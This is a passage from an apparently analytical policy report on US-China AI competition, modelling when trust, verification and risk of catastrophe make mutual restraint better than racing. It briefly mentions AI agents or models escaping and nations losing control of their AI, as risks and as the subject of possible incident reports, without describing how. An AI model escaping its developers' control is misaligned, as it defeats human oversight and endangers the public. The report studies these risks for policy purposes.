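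**Technical exchanges might leak technology.** A detailed report on how an agent escaped could help a rival build a better agent, or show the rival which networks are easy to break into. The governments can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what a report contains, and by testing only models that are already public. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Exchanges limited in this way will also reveal less about intentions, so each government has to decide how much secrecy it would give up to learn more.

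**Agreements might create false confidence.** American generals might worry less about Chinese autonomous weapons because Xi has promised to keep people involved, although nobody has defined the promise or can check it. This objection is harder to answer than the others, because the ban on biological weapons did give Western governments some unwarranted confidence. The best reply is that a government can sign a vague promise and still plan as if its rival had not. That takes discipline, particularly in an administration whose Treasury secretary has called the promise a major achievement.

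### Visibility or trust?

Some people hope that easy successes will build trust. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, said that starting with farm trade could "build more mutual trust" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But soybean purchases are easy to see and fairly cheap, so they are a poor guide to what China would do about AI.

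The Jewish World Review columnist who favours official talks has a more modest aim, that each side should see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. This is close to what Wagman means by confidence, and it has two practical advantages over trust. Governments can increase visibility gradually, for instance by sharing one set of test results or counting the chips in one data centre. What they learn also remains useful after Trump leaves office in January 2029, while trust based on his friendship with Xi may not last beyond then.

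Inspectors cannot see everything, so each government would still have to guess at the rest. Visibility is the better aim for now mainly because it reduces how much they have to guess.

### Reassuring the Party

Most American proposals address the fear of runaway AI, which Chinese officials rank below threats to the Party's rule. Washington could instead try to reassure Beijing about the Party's hold on power. This approach follows from The Strategist's account of why friendly American policies alarm Chinese leaders.

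Verbal assurances alone would do little to reduce suspicion. According to China's account of the 2022 Bali meeting, Biden told Xi that the United States did not seek to change China's political system. Chinese officials continued to suspect that it did, and they had some reason to. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to spread negative stories about Xi's government on Chinese social media.

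A more useful offer would be a mutual promise not to use AI-made videos or automated accounts to interfere in the other country's politics. Americans would also gain from this, since they accuse China of such interference. The promise could cover only the governments, because an American president cannot promise that journalists, exiles and software companies will not challenge the Party, and most Americans would not want him to.

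An expansionist state might sign such a promise and break it, because it is often hard to prove who runs a fake account. But companies sometimes catch these campaigns, so some breaches would come to light. An honest government would have trouble showing that it had kept the promise. If Washington ended its covert campaigns, Beijing might never find out.

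## How much does the choice of strategy depend on judging intentions correctly?

An American president has to choose an AI policy without knowing for certain what China wants. This uncertainty matters, since no single policy is best for every intention China might have. But the choice depends on China's intentions less than hawks and doves often suppose, because beliefs about how dangerous AI is can affect the choice more than beliefs about China.

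### Four strategies and three kinds of rival

The United States could race for a lasting lead, building advanced AI as fast as it can. It could follow McGuire's plan of maximum pressure with dialogue. It could hold back only if it sees good evidence that China is doing the same. Or it could hold back regardless of what China does. The table shows the worst plausible outcome of each strategy against three kinds of China. The entries are judgments, and other outcomes are possible in every cell.

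| | Security-seeking China | Expansionist China | Unconcerned China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a lasting lead | China would have held back, but races too, or attacks American data centres out of fear | Both race, and one loses control of its AI | The United States loses control of its AI while racing a country that was not trying to win |
| Maximum pressure with dialogue | China decides that Washington means to keep it down, and turns expansionist | China makes its own chips, catches up and no longer needs to bargain | China takes the safety talks for a pretext and ignores real warnings |
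| Conditional restraint | A false alarm ends an agreement that both wanted | China cheats undetected and takes the lead | China never joins, so both carry on as before |
| Unilateral restraint | China draws ahead, and a later Chinese leader exploits it | China gains a decisive lead and uses it | China draws ahead and loses control of its AI through carelessness |

Misjudging China's intentions does the most damage under unilateral restraint, because the United States would have no fallback if China turned out to be expansionist. Conditional restraint depends less on the initial judgment, because the United States can change course when it sees what China does. Racing also depends little on that judgment, but only because it could end in loss of control whatever China intends.

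*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American push for a lasting lead might turn China into the competitor that the United States was trying to beat. If China is unconcerned about the danger from AI, neither pressure nor friendliness will show it that the danger is real. It needs evidence, such as a frank report of how an American model escaped.

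### How much trust does restraint need?

The following model is this report's own illustration. It keeps two of the payoffs from Kydd's model of reassurance and lets the other two vary. A security-seeking United States gets:

- 2 if both countries hold back
- 1 if it races alone
- −*S* if it holds back and China races
- −*r* if both race

Let *t* be American trust in China, and assume for now that a security-seeking China holds back and any other China races. Holding back is then worth 2*t* − *S*(1 − *t*) on average, and racing is worth *t* − *r*(1 − *t*). If *S* is larger than *r*, holding back is better when

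*t* > (*S* − *r*) / (1 + *S* − *r*).

If *S* is no larger than *r*, any trust above zero is enough. With *S* = 1 and *r* = 0, the threshold is one half, as in Kydd's model.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 | *r* = 8 | *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Any trust |
| *S* = 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Any trust | Any trust | Any trust |

Suppose two American officials both put their trust in China at 0.6 and the harm from being exploited at 9. The first thinks a race between the two countries would be harmless, so she sets *r* at 0. The second thinks it would probably end in loss of control and sets *r* at 8. The first should race and the second should hold back, although they agree about China. Persuading the first official that Xi was sincere, and so raising her trust to 0.85, would not change her policy, but persuading her that a race was dangerous could, even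 if her view of Xi stayed the same.

The model leaves out a good deal. A security-seeking China will hold back only if it trusts the United States. If the probability that China is security-seeking is 0.9, but the probability that such a China would trust Washington enough is only 0.7, the probability to compare with the threshold is their product, 0.63. An unconcerned China also counts against restraint here because it would keep building, though it might do less harm with a lead than an expansionist China would. Real governments can partly slow down, watch each other and change their minds, while the countries in the model choose once.

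### Do only capabilities count?

Some hawks say that a government should plan for its rival's capabilities, because a rival can change its intentions much faster than it can build a data centre. This is a sensible way to estimate *S*. If China could do little harm with a lead in AI, its intentions would hardly matter.

British submarines carry enough nuclear weapons to destroy many American cities, and the Pentagon does not plan around them, because Americans are confident that Britain will not attack. Someone who looked only at capabilities would have to treat Britain like Russia. Washington also has to plan for the AI that China will have in 2030, which depends partly on what Chinese leaders decide to build.

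### Is racing a mistake whoever the rival is?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose because it makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They rank mutual restraint first, racing alone second, a race between both third, and holding back alone last, which makes the competition a stag hunt.

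If Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger, *r* is large and restraint requires less trust. But they assume that states put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They borrow these assumptions from advocates of racing to criticise those advocates on their own terms, which is fair, but the assumptions are still claims about what China's leaders want and believe. The first rules out a leader who would risk his country's survival for supremacy, and the second rules out a Chinese leadership unconcerned about superintelligence.

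The argument is also weaker if one country racing alone is as dangerous as two. Suppose any race, by either country or both, costs everyone a further *D*. The threshold becomes

(*S* − *r*) / (1 + *D* + *S* − *r*).

With *S* = 9 and *r* = 0, it falls from 0.90 to 0.50 when *D* is 8, and to 0.25 when *D* is 26. It never reaches zero, because America could still suffer from a Chinese accident if it held back. Trust can become unnecessary only because of the danger added by a second country joining the race, for instance if both countries cut corners. People who argue that AI is too dangerous to race for should therefore say how much of the danger comes from the race and how much would remain with a single reckless developer.

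### Can detection replace trust?

Wagman hopes that detection and penalties can substitute for trust. Suppose inspectors catch a Chinese breach with probability *m*, early enough for the United States to resume racing and lose only *r*. With *S* = 9 and *r* = 0, the level of trust needed for restraint falls from 0.90 to 0.82 if *m* is 0.5, to 0.47 if *m* is 0.9 and to 0.08 if *m* is 0.99. Inspections can therefore replace most of this trust, but only if they catch nearly all breaches in time.

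Judgments about intentions matter again once the inspectors find something odd. Suppose they report an anomaly in 5% of the years in which China is honest and 50% of the years in which it cheats. After such a report, an official who had put the chance of cheating at 10% should raise it to 53%, and one who had put it at 40% should raise it to 87%. On the same evidence, the first might ask for an explanation and the second might end the agreement. A country that badly wants to cheat will also work harder at hiding it, so *m* depends partly on what China wants.

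### What published models of AI races show

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country gets there first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and war.

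Accelerating against a careful rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, neither country has a reason to change course when both are careful or when both are accelerating. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so two careful countries have no reason to accelerate when *c* is above 2.

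The model assumes that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way, and it has no measure of trust. We can add one. If a country puts probability *t* on its rival being careful, it follows from the RAND payoffs that care is the better choice when *t* is greater than the gain divided by *c*. In the example, trust must exceed 0.50 if *c* is 4, but only 0.10 if *c* is 20. (This step is original to this report.)

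The same step helps with a popular argument on the forum LessWrong. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a race in which anyone building superintelligence would bring doom with some probability. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once that probability exceeds 10%. The author concludes that an agreement is then feasible, leaving aside messy politics, but that verification and assurance are the hard part.

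If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and the probability of doom is exactly 10%, a country would need complete trust (1.0) in its rival before it held back. The trust needed falls to 0.63 if the probability of doom is 15%, to 0.44 if it is 20% and to 0.11 if it is 50%. Showing that the race is a stag hunt therefore establishes only that some level of trust would be enough for a country to hold back.

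Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and find conditions under which a country should pause even if its rival races. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a country that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and measure the harm from losing control, *C*, on the same scale.

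Their formulas give two thresholds when the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, both will pause if each expects the other to, and both will race otherwise.
- If *C* is above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect.

Trust matters only in the middle range. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology narrows this range and lowers it to between about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be confident that it would win by racing.

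The results change when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both paused. It should then pause even if the other country races. But the country behind will race against a paused leader unless it puts *C* above about 3.9, more than twice the threshold when the two are level. Cutting corners is more tempting for the country behind because it has little chance of winning if it is careful. This conflicts with McGuire's expectation that China will be more willing to accept limits if it is further behind.

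Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, offer him some support. They model when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, if the laggard is not very capable or the two rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard refrains from doing so unless it catches up. So whether a larger American lead would calm China or make it reckless depends partly on how far behind China would be and on how hostile the two countries are, which is a question about intentions.

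Knowing more about a rival's capabilities does not always help either. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but may take more risks when they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory.

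The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two selfish firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each firm continually chooses its speed, while safety research advances at a fixed and slower rate. When the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

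If racing carries a low risk of disaster, the firms race. If the risk is high, the leader pauses whenever it gets too far ahead of safety research. In between, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. As a rough guide, suppose profits grow at 40% a year when both firms race and 20% when both keep pace with safety research. Two evenly matched firms then do better by pacing forever than by racing forever once the risk of disaster from racing reaches about 18% a year.

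Pacing doesn't require either firm to be well-meaning, which supports the view that intentions matter little. But both firms must recognise the danger, and each must see what the other is doing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, as American laboratories do for months at a time. Many American hawks would also dislike the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, because the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. If the two countries followed this strategy, the United States would lose its seven-month lead.

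Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If news of a rival's stop arrives too slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. The paper also examined trust, defined more narrowly than in this report as a belief that the rival is rational. When such trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a firm is irrational, so halving those odds would cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

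In most of these models, both players' aims are known and similar. The models show how danger, leads and secrecy affect a race, but are less informative about what happens when one government misjudges what the other wants. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both list differing beliefs as a subject for future work.

How close AGI is also matters. In a repeated version of the RAND model, careful development brings some benefit each year until AGI arrives. When the gain from accelerating exceeds the risk, only that benefit keeps the two countries careful. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given year rose from 10% to 50%, the benefit would have to be nine times as large to keep them careful. If China cooperated while AGI seemed distant, it might stop as AGI came near, even if its leaders' goals had not changed.

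### Which mistake costs more?

The threshold in our model depends on the relative size of two mistakes. Holding back against an expansionist China lowers the United States' payoff by *S* − *r*, from −*r* to −*S*. Racing against a security-seeking China lowers it by 1, from 2 to 1. With *S* = 9 and *r* = 6, the first mistake is three times as bad as the second, so trust must exceed three quarters for holding back to be the better choice.

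But the loss from the second mistake is only 1 if China holds back while the United States races, and it is hard to believe that any government would keep holding back. If a security-seeking China would race too, the United States ends up with −*r*, and the loss is 2 + *r*. The threshold becomes (*S* − *r*)/(*S* + 2). With *S* = 9 and *r* = 6, it falls from 0.75 to 0.27. A hawk who thinks China will respond to every American move should therefore demand much less trust than one who thinks America could race alone.

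The harm from trusting an expansionist China depends on how soon the United States notices that China is speeding up. A president who noticed after two months could probably recover, since American companies have more chips, but one who noticed after a year might never catch up. Nuclear weapons also limit the harm. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The leading country could not test a disarming strike in realistic conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a China in the lead could still do great harm to American companies and allies, but *S* is smaller than people who talk of a decisive advantage suppose.

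Provoking a security-seeking China can also be irreversible, because a frightened Chinese government might attack before the American lead grows too large. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that this danger depends on what leaders believe, so Fearon's argument prevents a war only if Chinese leaders accept it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how a United States with such a lead could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival. Making a large sacrifice in advance would not convince them, because an aggressive United States would make it too, having even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it finished its AI. They see more promise in putting assets in escrow, which Washington would get back only if it kept its promise. But a country that had become far richer and stronger through AI might not care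 about losing the assets, and a later president might have different aims.

Chinese leaders might not need complete reassurance about American intentions. Suppose, for illustration, that they see a 50% chance that AI can bring decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then threaten China's survival. Together, these give a 10% chance of the outcome they fear. Reassurance that cut the 40% to 20% would lower the overall risk to 5%, which might be enough to make an attack look worse than waiting.

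Neither mistake is always worse. Trusting an expansionist China is worse if AI quickly gives the leading country decisive power and cheating is hard to detect. Provoking a security-seeking China is worse if a race is very dangerous in itself, or if a frightened China might attack. Americans who say it is safer to assume the worst usually have only the first mistake in mind.

### When the strategy changes the rival

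So far we have treated China's intentions as fixed, but American policy may change them. Suppose the pressure in McGuire's plan puts China so far behind that, in the model with *r* = 3, exploitation would cost the United States 4 instead of 9. The trust needed for restraint then falls from 0.86 to 0.50. If trust is 0.6, an agreement that was too risky becomes worthwhile.

However, pressure might also convince a security-seeking China that it can be safe only by overtaking the United States. In this example, the plan works only if the chance of that is below one in six. At one in three, trust falls to 0.4 and the agreement again becomes unattainable. Nobody knows the real figure, but McGuire's argument depends on it, as does any argument against him based on the risk of provoking China.

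Restraint could also change China for the worse, because Chinese leaders who had been content with security might become more ambitious if they saw the United States give up its lead. This seems most likely if the restraint is unilateral, since China could then benefit without giving anything up.

Strategy also affects what each side can learn about the other's intentions. Suppose American trust, meaning the probability the United States assigns to China being security-seeking, is 0.6. If the United States races, an expansionist China would certainly race too, and a security-seeking one might do so with probability 0.9. Seeing China race should then lower trust only to 0.57. If the United States held back, and a security-seeking China raced with probability 0.2 and an expansionist one with probability 0.9, seeing China race should lower trust to 0.25. A government that races therefore has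 little basis for citing its rival's racing as proof of hostility.

Some measures make sense whatever China wants. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI, rather than racing or limiting the pace of AI. The aim is for the country to be able to avoid disaster however the technology develops. Stronger defences for power stations and computer networks would lower *S*, as McGuire's pressure is meant to do, without taking anything from China. Beijing might still object, because the United States would be freer to attack if it feared Chinese retaliation less.
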